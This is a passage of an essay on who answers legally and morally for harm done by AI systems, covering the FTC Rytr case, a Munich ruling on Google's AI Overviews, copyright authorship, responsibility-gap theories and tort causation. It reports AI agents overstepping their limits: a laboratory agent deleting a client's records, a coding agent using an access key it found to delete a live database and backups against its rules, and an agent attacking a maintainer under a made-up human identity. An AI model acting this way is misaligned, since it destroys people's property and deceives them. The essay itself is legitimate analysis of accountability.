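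Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that the FTC hadn't identified a single published review, true or false, that came from the review-writing tool. Pencils and printers can also produce fake reviews. The FTC's older cases against suppliers involved goods that were deceptive in themselves, such as clothing with false wool labels, or had no honest use, such as punch boards made for illegal lotteries. A review-writing tool has an obvious honest use, because a customer can correct the draft before posting it. Ferguson concluded that the supplier of such a product is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to break the law. His example was a clockmaker that licensed its famous trademark to another firm, knew that the firm was using it to cheat buyers, and did nothing.

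Ferguson's side won in December 2025, when the FTC set the order aside (Broadband Breakfast, *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr*, 2025). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) summarises the agency's reasons, which closely follow the dissent: the complaint had not alleged that Rytr wrote any deceptive marketing itself, that its product was inherently deceptive, or that it had reason to know what its users would do.

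Brinsa thinks the dissent and the Austin remarks fit together, since direction, knowledge and control are what count in both. They do fit when someone gives an order and the tool carries it out, but the laboratory's deleted folder is a harder case. The director told the agent to stay within a storage budget, and nobody told it to destroy a client's records. The developer had no reason to know about this laboratory or its files. Ferguson could answer that the laboratory had reason to know what might happen when it let an agent delete files unsupervised. That is a good answer, but it accuses the laboratory of being careless with permissions, which is different from ordering the harm.

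### Google's own words

In May 2026 a regional court in Munich went further than Ferguson by holding Google responsible for a model's output without asking what the company knew (LG München I, 2026). The case concerned the AI Overviews that Google displays above its search results. In January, when people searched for a Munich publishing house together with the German word for "scam", a search that Google's autocomplete suggested, the overview linked the publisher to subscription traps, invoices for services supposedly agreed in telephone calls that never took place, and a habit of changing names. The publisher and a company it owns said that the system had mixed them up with unrelated firms.

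Google argued that these were not its assertions. It said that a search engine only displays what third parties have written, so it should be liable only after someone has pointed out an obvious violation. This argument relies on the European Union's Digital Services Act, under which companies that merely host other people's content are generally not liable for it until they learn that it is illegal. The Munich judges held Google directly liable because the overviews were its own content, so this protection didn't apply. They granted most of what the publishers had asked for and ordered Google to stop making the claims or face fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

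PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports the court's reasons: the overviews are in the system's own words, they contained claims that appear in none of the sources, and treating them as search results would leave the victims with no remedy. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the judges also rejected the defence that users should check the answers themselves. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, finds the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. Google told Xpert.Digital (2026) in June that it intended to appeal.

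The ruling is the tool view's best legal support so far, but it supports the view less than the phrase "own content" suggests. The law gave the judges two categories, Google's content and other people's. The claims appeared on nobody else's website, so they had to be Google's. The judges had no category for statements that a model came up with, and didn't need one to decide the case. Their point about victims is a reason to make someone accountable, whoever the author was. German law also lets a victim obtain an order to stop without proving fault, whereas damages generally require intent or negligence. A defender of the split view can therefore accept the whole result and say that the model composed the falsehood and Google has to answer for it.

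The same is true of a popular argument from incentives. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, welcomes the Munich ruling and argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company that hires human writers is liable for their mistakes. If it could escape that liability by using AI writers, it would have a strong incentive to replace people with machines. Schneier also cites Air Canada, which failed to persuade a tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for its own promises. The incentive argument is a sound reason to hold companies accountable, but it doesn't show that the agent didn't write the words. Human writers are fully the authors of what they write, and the company is still liable for their mistakes.

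### A picture without an author

American courts have addressed authorship more directly in a copyright dispute. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He listed the Creativity Machine, a program he had built, as the picture's author and himself as its owner. The US Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The judges relied on the wording of the Copyright Act, under which a copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, some rights pass to the author's surviving spouse and children, and an author's nationality can matter. They concluded that the author has to be a human being because these provisions make little sense for a machine. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in March 2026, so the decision stands.

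This looks like a victory for the tool view. But the tool view makes two claims, that the machine isn't the author and that some person is, and the court accepted only the first. Thaler had also argued that he was the picture's author himself, because he had built and used the machine. The judges declined to consider this, since he had given up the argument before the Copyright Office. The Office's own guidance, published in January 2025, is that writing a prompt does not normally give a user enough control over the result to be its author. So when a program makes a picture from a short prompt, there may be no copyright author at all. (Scientific journals also refuse to list AI systems as authors, largely because a system can't take responsibility for a paper. This is the premise the two views share, applied to credit.)

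Copyright authorship is a condition of ownership, and a court can deny it to a machine without deciding whose choices best explain the picture. Still, anyone who holds that people author whatever their tools produce has to explain why courts are so unwilling to call them the authors when the product is valuable.

### Outcomes that nobody chose

The main objection to the tool view is that it explains little about outcomes that no person chose or understood. Nobody at Google decided to accuse a book publisher of running a scam. Schneier cites tests in which about 10% of AI Overviews contained mistakes and, based on more than five trillion searches a year, estimates 16,000 wrong summaries a second. That figure is too high, because not every search produces an overview. But even at a hundredth of that rate, no editor could read all the wrong summaries, let alone intend them.

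The tool view is hard to apply to laws that require intention. Zweifel-Keegan describes the testimony of Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, at a Senate hearing on rogue AI. Ohm agrees with Ferguson that agents do not act independently of the people who create them. But the main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to a person who "intentionally" gains access to a computer. A researcher who sets an agent to attack a simulation doesn't intend to enter a real company's network, and on the tool view the agent has no intentions of its own. If the agent does enter that network, nobody intended the break-in, and it is unclear whether anyone has committed the offence. The White House wants to rely on lawsuits to keep AI safe, without new rules, but *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports experts' warnings that existing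 law may not cover such agents.

Defenders of the tool view can reply that choosing to deploy such a system is the authored act. Brinsa's example is PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. In April 2026 a coding agent there ran into a problem with a password. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database, along with the backups. The agent broke PocketOS's written safety rules, but Brinsa argues that it never exceeded the access it had. People had left a powerful key where the agent could find it, and the cloud platform didn't require confirmation for the deletion. On this account, people build an agent's autonomy when they choose the model, connect it to tools and decide what needs approval.

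This is a strong argument for holding people accountable, though its point about access is disputable, since a cleaner who finds the key to a safe hasn't been given permission to open it. It is a much weaker argument about authorship. PocketOS also chose to deploy the agent on the days when it deleted nothing, so that choice explains the company's exposure to the risk but not what happened in those nine seconds. The argument also has an implausible result when the outcome is good. If switching on the agent makes the laboratory's director the author of the deletion, it also makes the director the author of the new molecule, which few chemists would accept.

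A defender of the tool view could fall back on saying that people authored the risk. The dispute with the split view over costs would then be largely verbal, but two practical differences would remain. The first favours the tool view. In the Rytr dissent, the toolmaker is protected because an independent customer does the lying. If an agent is only a tool, a company whose agent causes harm has no one independent to blame. The second difference favours the split view. Investigators who are sure that an agent only did what it was told have little reason to look for bad tendencies in it. Anthropic found the recklessness in its models only when it went back and examined their reasoning.

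### Personhood in pieces

For outcomes that nobody chose, the personhood view holds the AI system itself accountable. The most developed recent version comes from *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Google DeepMind. The paper argues that communities confer personhood to solve practical problems, as they have done for companies and, in New Zealand, for the Whanganui River. It therefore asks which duties and rights would be helpful to give to which systems, rather than whether a system has some hidden property that makes it a person.

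On this account, personhood is a bundle whose parts can be granted separately. The idea draws on Edella Schlager and Elinor Ostrom's work on property, which showed that ownership consists of separate rights, so that someone may be entitled to use a piece of land but not to sell it. A legislature could likewise make an AI system able to sign contracts and pay damages without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious. The system would also need to be "addressable", meaning that others can identify it, communicate with it and make it bear consequences. Bodies and identity papers make people addressable, and a registered office does the same for a company. An AI system could have an entry in a public register or a cryptographic identity. The proposal covers persistent agents, which keep a memory and a history, and not the underlying models, which may be running in thousands of places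 at once.

The hard case is an agent with no owner. A program might earn enough money to pay for its own servers, keep running after its owner dies, and cause harm years later. Or volunteers around the world might have written the code, and nobody can tell who started it running. In either case, a victim would not find a responsible person.

Leibo and colleagues borrow a solution from maritime law. Ships can do enormous damage, and their owners are often abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so the law allows a claimant to sue the ship itself. A court can arrest the vessel and, if the owners don't turn up to defend it and pay, sell it and give the proceeds to the claimant. By analogy, a court could seize an AI agent's working capital or "arrest" its core software.

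This proposal abandons the premise that the author of a harm must also be the one who answers for it, which the personhood view was supposed to share with the tool view. Courts can arrest a ship after a collision because it is valuable and within reach, though nobody thinks the ship is the author of the collision. Leibo and colleagues would likewise make an agent answer for harm because that is useful, whether or not the harm expresses anything about the agent. Anyone who wants AI systems to answer *because* they are authors would have to show that these systems meet something like Watson's standard for attributability, and the evidence on current models is mixed at best.

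### What an AI system could lose

Whether sanctions on an AI system would work depends on their purpose. If the aim is to compensate victims, the system's money would serve as well as anyone's until it ran out. But a defendant with nothing beyond its own assets may have very little left after a disaster, which makes the maritime precedent less reassuring than it seems. An American statute of 1851 allows shipowners who did not know of the fault to limit what they pay to the value of the ship after the voyage, plus the earnings of the trip. After the *Titanic* sank, its owners asked American courts to limit their liability to about $92,000, which covered the salvaged lifeboats and the fares and freight. The Supreme Court held in 1914 that they could invoke the statute, though they later settled for more.

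Shutting an agent down could prevent further harm, but software, unlike a ship, can be copied, so a court that arrests one copy of an open-source agent hasn't arrested the others. The court would also need the cooperation of whoever runs the servers. The example overlooks the role of a hosting company that takes the agent's money and can switch it off. A legislature could make the host answer for agents that have no known owner. In the case of the dead owner, ordinary inheritance law would usually pass the program and its earnings to the heirs or to the state. An agent with no heirs to claim it, no known creator and no cooperative host is possible, but much rarer than one that belongs to a company.

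Deterrence is the most doubtful aim. Arresting a ship works mainly because the owner will post security to get it back. If an agent has no owner, the threat has to influence the agent itself. A program built to keep paying for its servers might respond to the prospect of losing its capital. But Anthropic found no sign that the models in its incidents had goals beyond the task, and a system without such goals has nothing to protect. A court could order someone to retrain it, which might improve its behaviour but would be closer to repair than to punishment.

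### Thin companies and empty ones

A legislature could require every AI person to hold a minimum sum or carry insurance before it starts work. This would help victims, but someone has to provide the capital or pay the first premium, usually the firm that wants the agent's services. Lawmakers could simply require that firm to insure itself, as they require drivers to do, and legal personhood would then add little more than a name for the policy. The exception is again the ownerless agent, which could pay premiums from its earnings, provided that hosts and payment services refused to deal with uninsured agents.

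How high to set the minimum is a serious problem, and it has already come up with limited companies. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi had run over a pedestrian. The company that owned the taxi had two cabs and the $10,000 of insurance that the law required. According to the complaint, Carlton held shares in this company and nine others like it, each with no more than two cabs. New York's highest court held that the companies' lack of money did not by itself make Carlton personally liable, and that if the compulsory insurance was too low, the legislature should raise it. A firm could do the same with AI persons by giving each risky job to a separate agent with a small bank balance.

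*Of, for, and by the people* (2017), a paper by Bryson, Diamantis and Grant on legal personhood for machines, warns that people would use artificial persons to shield themselves from liability. The International Tin Council, an organisation of governments that bought tin to support its price, is a well-known example of a legal person that could not pay. It ran out of money in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds, and Britain's highest court held that its creditors could not sue the member states. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, and more than 150 experts objected in an open letter. By 2020 the Parliament was saying that AI systems should not have legal personality.

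Limited companies are still worth having, despite the example of the taxi owners, partly because there are always people inside them. Courts can sometimes look behind a company that its owners have abused, and directors can be personally liable for their own wrongs. The Munich order against Google provides for detaining members of its management if the company disobeys. If an AI were a legal person without directors, a court would have nobody to detain. So personhood seems defensible for agents that really have no one behind them. For other agents it seems a bad idea unless the people behind them remain liable as well, and personhood with that condition is close to the split view.

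Several American states have already ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho barred it in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah prohibited its government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person in 2024. The same laws also exclude animals and features of the natural environment, so they were aimed at least as much at the kind of personhood that New Zealand gave the Whanganui River. Under them, an AI system can't be the defendant, but they don't specify who should be instead. A bill that Ohio legislators introduced in 2025 would make a system's owner or user responsible for the harm it causes.

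These bans may also leave a loophole. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could set up a limited liability company in the United States, write an operating agreement that obliges the company to follow an AI system's decisions, and then withdraw as its last member. The company would be an ordinary legal person, able to own property and be sued, but an AI system would control it and it would have no human members. Many state statutes dissolve a company after about 90 days without members, and it is uncertain whether a court would accept the arrangement. The Ohio bill would close the loophole by barring AI systems from managing companies.

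## The view that people cannot fairly answer for what they did not author

If an AI system ran a company without members, its victims would have no person to claim from. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that victims can end up in much the same position even when many people are involved, because none of those people had enough control over the machine to answer for it fairly. This directly challenges the split view, because Matthias agrees that the machine made the decision and concludes that the people around it are excused.

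### Control and prediction

Matthias begins with ordinary machines. Makers tell buyers what a machine will do, in a manual or through common understanding, and this hands control of it to the user. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. No manual can list the actions of a machine that changes its own rules while it works. From there the argument runs roughly as follows:

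1. We can fairly hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had control over what led to it.
2. To control a machine, she must be able to predict what it will do and decide on that basis how to use it.
3. A machine that goes on learning after it leaves the factory does some things that neither its maker nor its user can predict.
4. So nobody has control over those actions.
5. So we cannot fairly hold anybody responsible for them.

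Cases of this kind make up what Matthias calls the responsibility gap. Society could avoid it by giving up learning machines, but Matthias thinks this is unrealistic.

In one example, a lift in an office tower adjusts its own settings based on the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the lift is no longer running on its factory settings. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, then knocks over a small child.

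Unlike these machines, most of today's agents run on language models that developers finish training before release, so people can test the same model that a customer will run. This makes the model's behavior easier to predict, but prediction is still difficult because the model's choices also depend on instructions and files that the testers have never seen.

### Predicting the kind of harm

The step from control to prediction is the doubtful one, given Matthias's own account of machine learning. The lift learns by trial and error, and Matthias stresses that errors are therefore an unavoidable feature of such a system, not a flaw in the product. But this means the manufacturer knows when it sells the lift that the lift will sometimes strand somebody, and it can cap every wait at five minutes without knowing whom or when. Similarly, people can realise that a fast-moving robot and a small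 child in the same flat will sooner or later collide, even if they don't foresee the gallop.

The laboratory is in the same position. Nobody could have predicted that the agent would mistake that particular folder for a duplicate. But an agent with permission to delete files was likely to delete the wrong file eventually, which is why people keep backups.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that a military commander who deploys a weapon she knows is unpredictable can be culpable if it unlawfully kills civilians, and so can a car company's manager who puts an unpredictable vehicle on the road. They are less sure about the engineers, who have less say in such decisions.

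None of this covers kinds of harm that nobody had thought of. If the agent had freed up storage by writing to the client and persuading it to cancel its contract, Matthias's description would fit much better. But the excuse soon stops being valid, because once the incident is widely known, the next laboratory can't claim to be surprised.

### Who bears the loss

Matthias says early on that the argument will not usually need to distinguish moral responsibility from legal liability. But the distinction matters, because the conclusion is far more plausible about blame than about costs.

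One example is a program that checks biopsy images for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers tuned it to miss very few cancers, which means it raises more false alarms. A patient who gets a false alarm may face weeks of fear and expense. If the designers were open about the program's limits, it is hard to see what we could blame them for. A health service that relies on the program could still owe the patient a prompt second test and travel costs.

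Matthias also describes a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars from Earth, with a signal delay of 20 minutes. The vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost collectively, as it does with other accidents through taxes and insurance. This seems right in the Mars case, where the space agency lost its own vehicle. But when the laboratory's agent destroys a client's records, the loss falls on someone outside the laboratory. Holding nobody responsible leaves that loss with the client, who had less control over the agent than anyone.

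The appeal to fairness therefore tends to support making the laboratory pay. If it is unfair to burden people with what they could not avoid, the client has the best claim to that protection. The laboratory, like the employer and the farmer, can fairly be made to pay for a risk it chose to run, even if it did nothing wrong, though blaming it would require more. Matthias nearly concedes part of the point when he allows in a note that a manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* learning lifts without warning buyers of the dangers.

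### Four gaps, and which of them the split view can close

Victims usually want more than money. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps, and a rule that makes somebody pay does not close any of them by itself.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call Matthias's gap a culpability gap, in which something has gone wrong and everyone involved has a good excuse. The split view closes part of it by blaming people for what they did themselves, such as deploying a system they knew to be unpredictable. The rest stays open, since sometimes everyone will have taken reasonable care. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller think this is tolerable. Bridges occasionally collapse without anyone being to blame, and we accept that if the builders made the risk as low as the technology allowed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that people broadly agree on what counts as reasonable care in building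 a bridge, whereas for AI that is disputed. They also worry that engineers who set the standard themselves may honestly find that nobody was at fault. That worry is a good reason to have outsiders set the standard, but a weak reason to think that someone must be to blame for every accident.

A different gap arises when a doctor relies on an opaque system and can't explain a diagnosis to her patient. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call this a gap in moral accountability, though it is a gap in answerability. The split view does little to help, because making the doctor accountable for the diagnosis doesn't enable her to explain it. If the model is the author, she can only report its reasons second-hand.

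Public officials have a stricter duty to explain themselves to courts, parliaments and citizens. A gap in public accountability appears when discretion moves from officials to programmers and data analysts, often at private firms. In some American states, contractors could not or would not explain why their software had misallocated welfare benefits. The split view can formally close this gap by naming an official who has to answer, but to close it in practice, a government would also have to refuse to buy systems from makers who won't disclose how the systems work.

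The remaining gap concerns active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm. This gap exists when engineers or managers don't regard prevention as their job, or lack the skill or the will to do it. The split view closes it only if expecting to answer for harm later makes people more careful. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci doubt that legal liability alone can do this, because the law mostly responds to harm that someone can prove, and a rich company can afford to pay.

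Their own remedy is "meaningful human control", which has two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the whole arrangement of people and machines must respond to the relevant human reasons. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved must understand what the system can and can't do and know that others may rightly hold her responsible for it.

### Accepting a role

Someone might fill the gap by agreeing to take responsibility. Matthias's account of ordinary machines already relies on such agreement, because a user who puts a machine to work signals that she accepts responsibility for it. People can also accept responsibility for things they can't predict. A woman who guarantees her brother's loan has no control over whether he repays it, and she may not expect him to default. But if she understood what she was signing, she can't complain that the bank is unfair when it asks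 her for the money.

In 2015 the philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed a "blank check" for military robots, under which a person of high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* applies a similar idea to medicine, where people would accept the responsibility that an opaque system leaves unassigned, for instance when a radiologist defers to its reading of a scan.

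Agreement is a good basis for assigning burdens. A loan's guarantor has to pay if the borrower defaults, but nobody thinks that the guarantor defaulted. Similarly, an officer who has accepted responsibility for a robot may owe its victims an apology, a pension and perhaps her resignation. But if she did everything right, imprisoning her would be as unjust as imprisoning an innocent person who volunteered for it.

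The agreement also has to be voluntary. A laboratory that adopts an agent to save money has made a choice it can reverse next year. A staff chemist whose manager adds the agent's logs to her duties may have had no say, and she gets no share of the savings.

### The person nearest the accident

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argued in 2019 that a human operator in the chemist's position can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for an accident they had little control over while the technology and its makers keep their reputation. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver.

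One of her cases is the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, in March 1979. Some pumps failed and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to let off pressure and should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light on the control panel had gone out, which the operators took to mean that the valve was shut, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. More than a hundred alarms were going off, and another instrument indicated too much water in the system. So the operators cut back the emergency cooling, which had started automatically, and part of the core melted.

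A presidential commission found that the operators' actions were the main factor that turned a minor fault into a serious accident. It also criticised their training, their instructions and the design of the control room. Eighteen months before the accident, the same kind of valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made the same mistake. An engineer at the firm that built both reactors had urged the company to warn its customers, but the warning never reached the operators in Pennsylvania. Elish argues that control was spread across designers, managers, automatic systems and operators, while the public story was largely one of human error.

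Some people outside the control room knew enough to prevent this accident, whereas Matthias's argument might lead us to expect that nobody was responsible for it. The danger was that the wrong people would be blamed, and the split view carries the same danger. The claim "people are accountable" is true of both the engineer's employer and the operator, but it is much easier to apply to the operator. A role can make it fair to blame the laboratory's chemist only if it comes with the means of doing the job.

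### A recruiter who decides nothing

The operators at Three Mile Island had too little control. A person can also have plenty of control and still not have made the decision attributed to her.

In *Owning Decisions* (*Science and Engineering Ethics*), Zeiser (2024) imagines a recruiter, Susan, with many applicants for one job. If she read every application herself, she would weigh gender balance against team spirit and specialist skills, and would prefer a good work ethic but be wary of workaholics. The choice would be hers because it would express what she values as a recruiter. Instead she uses an AI tool that ranks the candidates. She has a fair idea of how it works, but she can't tell how it weighs experience against education or how it evaluates a commitment to diversity.

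If Susan follows the ranking, she still made the hire, and her company can blame her for it. But the hire reflects value judgments that she never endorsed. Zeiser calls this an attributability gap. It can exist even when the tool gets every fact right, because the tool may weigh those facts differently than Susan would.

Zeiser considers letting users see and endorse the tool's values, letting them adjust those values, and restricting the tool to facts. The last is harder than it looks because even a program that reports only that a mole may be cancerous, and leaves the choice of treatment to the doctor, depends on its designers' choices about which data to collect and how to define what they are looking for. Zeiser accepts that ownership of a decision is a matter of degree and that we don't always need it. Where we care mainly about having someone to blame or sue, it might be enough for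 a person to accept responsibility in advance for whatever the tool decides.

Walton (2026), in *The Decision No One Authored*, describes a similar case with a different emphasis. A firm buys a hiring system, trained on the firm's past records, that predicts who will be a "high performer" and returns a shortlist. The recruiter can always override it, and the firm can say exactly who signed off on each decision. Both conditions for meaningful human control seem to hold, but nobody decided what "high performer" should mean for this job at this firm. Walton calls this an answerability gap because we could ask many people for reasons, but none of them made the judgment in question.

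Letting the recruiter endorse the system's values would satisfy Zeiser but not Walton, who thinks being ready to defend a standard is different from having chosen it. For Walton, somebody must have made the choice, though it may be somebody far removed from the recruiter. Walton wants people to use their judgment in deciding five things: what the system is for, what counts as a good result, how to check it, whether to act on it, and who stands behind the final product.

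A physician who uses AI to draft her notes can meet this standard without slowing down much. Her profession worked out what a good medical record is, and she adopted its standards when she joined. She corrects the draft against what happened during the visit, and nothing enters the record until she signs. The system may have written nearly every word, but Walton would still call her the author, because "author" here means someone who has exercised judgment that she can answer for. The hiring firm never adopted a definition of merit, but bought a product that contained one.

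Walton contrasts the recruiter with Elish's operators, who had too little control, but expects her to be blamed as they were. Blame "runs downhill" to the most junior and replaceable person involved. The firm dismisses her, and her successor gets the same ranking from the same system.

Walton makes a good case that the recruiter shouldn't take the blame, but it doesn't follow that nobody should. Somebody at the firm had the authority to ask what the product was predicting and didn't, and failing to make a judgment that was yours to make is an ordinary fault. Walton seems to agree, placing the failure mainly in the institution. Missing authorship therefore excuses people in Matthias's argument but is the main charge against the firm in the hiring case.

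The hiring case also causes some trouble for the split view, because the model isn't clearly the author either. Old personnel records and a vendor's default setting explain the shortlist at least as well as any choice the model made. A defender of the split view can't assume that the model authored a decision just because no person did.

### An agent without a known operator

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue in *No One to Blame* that accountability is unachievable in some arrangements, however hard people try. They drew up 20 diagnostic questions from the research literature and interviews with 27 AI professionals, then applied them to OpenClaw, a free program that lets anyone run an AI agent. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent proposed a change to an open-source software project, then attacked the volunteer maintainer who rejected it. The agent used an invented human identity,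 and nobody could identify the person running it, which left the agent as the only identifiable actor. Of the 20 conditions that undermine accountability, 17 were present.

The volunteer's problem was real, but it resembles that of someone hit by a driver who doesn't stop. A person who could fairly answer may well exist but is hard to find. "However hard people try" also applies only while the arrangement stays as it is. Nguyen and colleagues accept that changing it can make accountability possible, and a rule requiring hosting companies to know who runs each agent would be such a change.

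### An impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, make a more ambitious claim. Their paper, published in April 2026, offers a theorem about groups of people and AI agents that influence one another. They describe responsibility for an outcome as a set of shares, which can go to AI agents as well as to people, and they set four axioms for a legitimate division:

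- **Attributability.** Only those whose actions made a difference to the outcome may have a share. (This is a causal test, and much weaker than what Watson meant by the word.)
- **Foreseeability bound.** Nobody's share may be larger than the probability that she could have given to the outcome, considering what she knew and what she was about to do.
- **Non-vacuity.** For every type of outcome, somebody must have more than a trivial share.
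- **Completeness.** The shares must add up to exactly 100%.

The theorem concerns loops. In a hospital, for example, a diagnostic model might pass its findings to a treatment model, which advises a physician, whose updates go back to the diagnostic model. Tibebu and Shemtaga give each AI agent two scores from 0 to 1, one for how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve and one for how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. The product of the two scores measures the agent's autonomy. Let A be the lowest product among the AI agents in such loops, and let n be the number of members in the smallest loop that contains both humans and AI agents.

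The proof is short. Some outcomes arise only from the interaction within the loop, so by attributability only its n members can have shares in them. Each member's forecast depends on what the autonomous agents will do, and Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that this limits how well anyone can foresee those outcomes to a probability of 1 − A. By the foreseeability bound, no share can then exceed 1 − A, and all the shares together can't exceed n × (1 − A). Completeness requires them to reach 1. That is impossible when n × (1 − A) is less than 1, or in other words when A is greater than 1 − 1/n. This threshold is the "accountability horizon". (The proof makes no use of non-vacuity.)

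For a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.67. In the hospital example A is 0.175, so a legitimate division exists. In an imagined trading firm A is 0.62, close to the threshold. If the firm's agents became slightly more autonomous and A rose to 0.7, the three members could carry at most 3 × 0.3, or 90%, of the responsibility, and the other 10% would belong to nobody. If the AI systems only send their work forward to people and get nothing back, there is no loop and the theorem doesn't apply. Tibebu and Shemtaga also ran the calculation on 3,000 randomly generated groups. They say this checks that the model is consistent, not that it describes any real deployment.

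### Which axiom to give up

A defender of the split view should reject the foreseeability bound. It treats an outcome as foreseeable only to the extent that it was probable, which is wrong even for blame. A drunk driver's chance of killing someone on a given trip is far below 1%, but if he does kill someone, nobody would say that his share of the responsibility must be below 1%. He could foresee a risk of that kind, and he took it for no good reason. The bound is even less plausible for costs, since an employer pays for an employee's careless driving without having foreseen the accident.

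Completeness is also open to question. Kiener's engineer and car owner each answer for the whole crash, and courts sometimes let a victim claim the full amount from any one of several wrongdoers, so responsibility needn't be a fixed total that people divide. But giving up the fixed total would not be enough to escape the theorem, because the bound would still keep the sum of the shares below 100%.

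The split view can keep attributability, because the people it holds accountable normally made a difference. The hospital bought the system and the developer trained the models, and different decisions by either could have led to different outcomes. The theorem excludes them only by assuming that nobody outside the loop affects what happens in it. Tibebu and Shemtaga support this assumption by pointing out that an outsider's action doesn't change the rules by which the members of the loop behave. But it can easily change the information to which they apply those rules.

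Their limit on foresight also looks doubtful. A person can predict the result very well while knowing little about what an agent believes. A trader who has no idea how the trading agents think may still know from experience that they lose money on nine days out of ten.

Anyone who thinks only people can answer for outcomes has a further reason to reject the bound. The hospital's loop contains one physician and two models. By Tibebu and Shemtaga's figures, the physician's share of some outcomes can't exceed 82.5%, so at least 17.5% goes to software. On the split view, software can't answer for anything, so part of the responsibility would already be missing in a case that counts as safe under the theorem.

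The bound protects people like the operators at Three Mile Island, so rejecting it has dangers. Tibebu and Shemtaga note that an organisation can keep highly autonomous agents and still allocate all the responsibility if it names one human overseer to carry a share, whether or not she had any effect on the outcome. That person would be a moral crumple zone. The split view therefore needs some other limit on what people must answer for. A reasonable limit is that people should bear costs only for risks they chose to run or roles they freely accepted, and blame only for their own faults. Under this limit, the chemist would not be blamed for the deletion, however foreseeable it was, because it happened hours before she opened the log and she could not have stopped it.

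## Whether an AI system's own choice relieves people of legal liability

If the client sues the laboratory over its lost records, the laboratory's lawyers could turn Matthias's argument into a defence. They could argue that the director set a harmless goal and the agent chose to delete the folder, so the agent's choice was a superseding cause, which should end the laboratory's liability. Judges have heard this claim for more than a century about thieves, vandals and careless smokers, and they have several ways of testing it. The tests usually give the same result. When they don't, the outcome can depend on whether the later actor knew what it was doing, which is hard to establish about an AI model.

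### What makes a later act superseding

In one variation of the café example, the owner has left the cellar hatch open on the pavement, and a jogger bumps into the woman on her way to work, causing her to fall in. In another, an old enemy notices the hatch, waits for her and pushes her in.

American courts mostly ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the later act. Bumps are much easier to foresee on a busy pavement than ambushes, so the owner would normally be liable in the jogger's case but not in the enemy's. The result often depends on how precisely a defendant must foresee what happens. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980), a contractor had dug up a street without putting a proper barrier around the workers. A driver who had neglected his epilepsy medicine had a seizure, drove into the site and hit a worker and a kettle of boiling enamel, which splashed over him. The contractor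 blamed the driver, but New York's highest court held that a jury could still find the contractor liable, because it was enough to foresee that a car might enter the site for any reason.

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), Hart and the legal scholar Tony Honoré instead looked at the quality of the later act. Someone who freely and deliberately brings about the harm, knowing the relevant facts, normally counts as its cause, and whoever merely provided the opportunity does not. An act isn't free if, for example, a threat or an emergency forced it. The café owner therefore remains liable when the jogger pushes someone by accident, but not when the enemy does, because the enemy's push meets every condition.

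Liability can depend on the later actor's state of mind, as a Kentucky case from 1910 shows. A railway tank car came off the tracks, petrol ran into the street, and a man struck a match. He said he was lighting a cigar, but other evidence suggested that he had meant to start a fire. The court held that the railway could be liable for the explosion if the man had been careless but not if he had been malicious, even though the petrol and the match were the same in either case.

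The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts makes the later actor's state of mind much less important. Under section 29, a defendant is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made his conduct wrongful, and section 34 applies the same limit when someone else's act also contributed. In one of the Institute's illustrations, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks a toe. The hunter was careless because the gun might go off, so he isn't liable for the broken toe.

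This rule explains why people aren't excused when a risk they had a duty to guard against occurs. In a 1948 English case, a decorator went out for wallpaper and left a house unlocked, and a thief walked in and took some jewellery. The theft was free, informed and deliberate, yet the decorator had to pay, because the reason for locking a door is to keep thieves out. If a theft excused him, the duty to lock up would be worthless, since nobody needs to enforce it until there has been a theft. Hart and Honoré treated such cases as exceptions to their rule, but in the Restatement these cases follow from the rule itself. Section 19 adds that conduct can be negligent because it gives other people an opportunity to misbehave.

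The laboratory is in the decorator's position. Letting an agent delete files without backups was careless because the agent might choose the wrong ones, so the laboratory can't use that choice as an excuse when it happens. The laboratory would have a much stronger defence if the agent had instead written to the client and persuaded it to cancel its contract, because the missing backups would have nothing to do with that loss.

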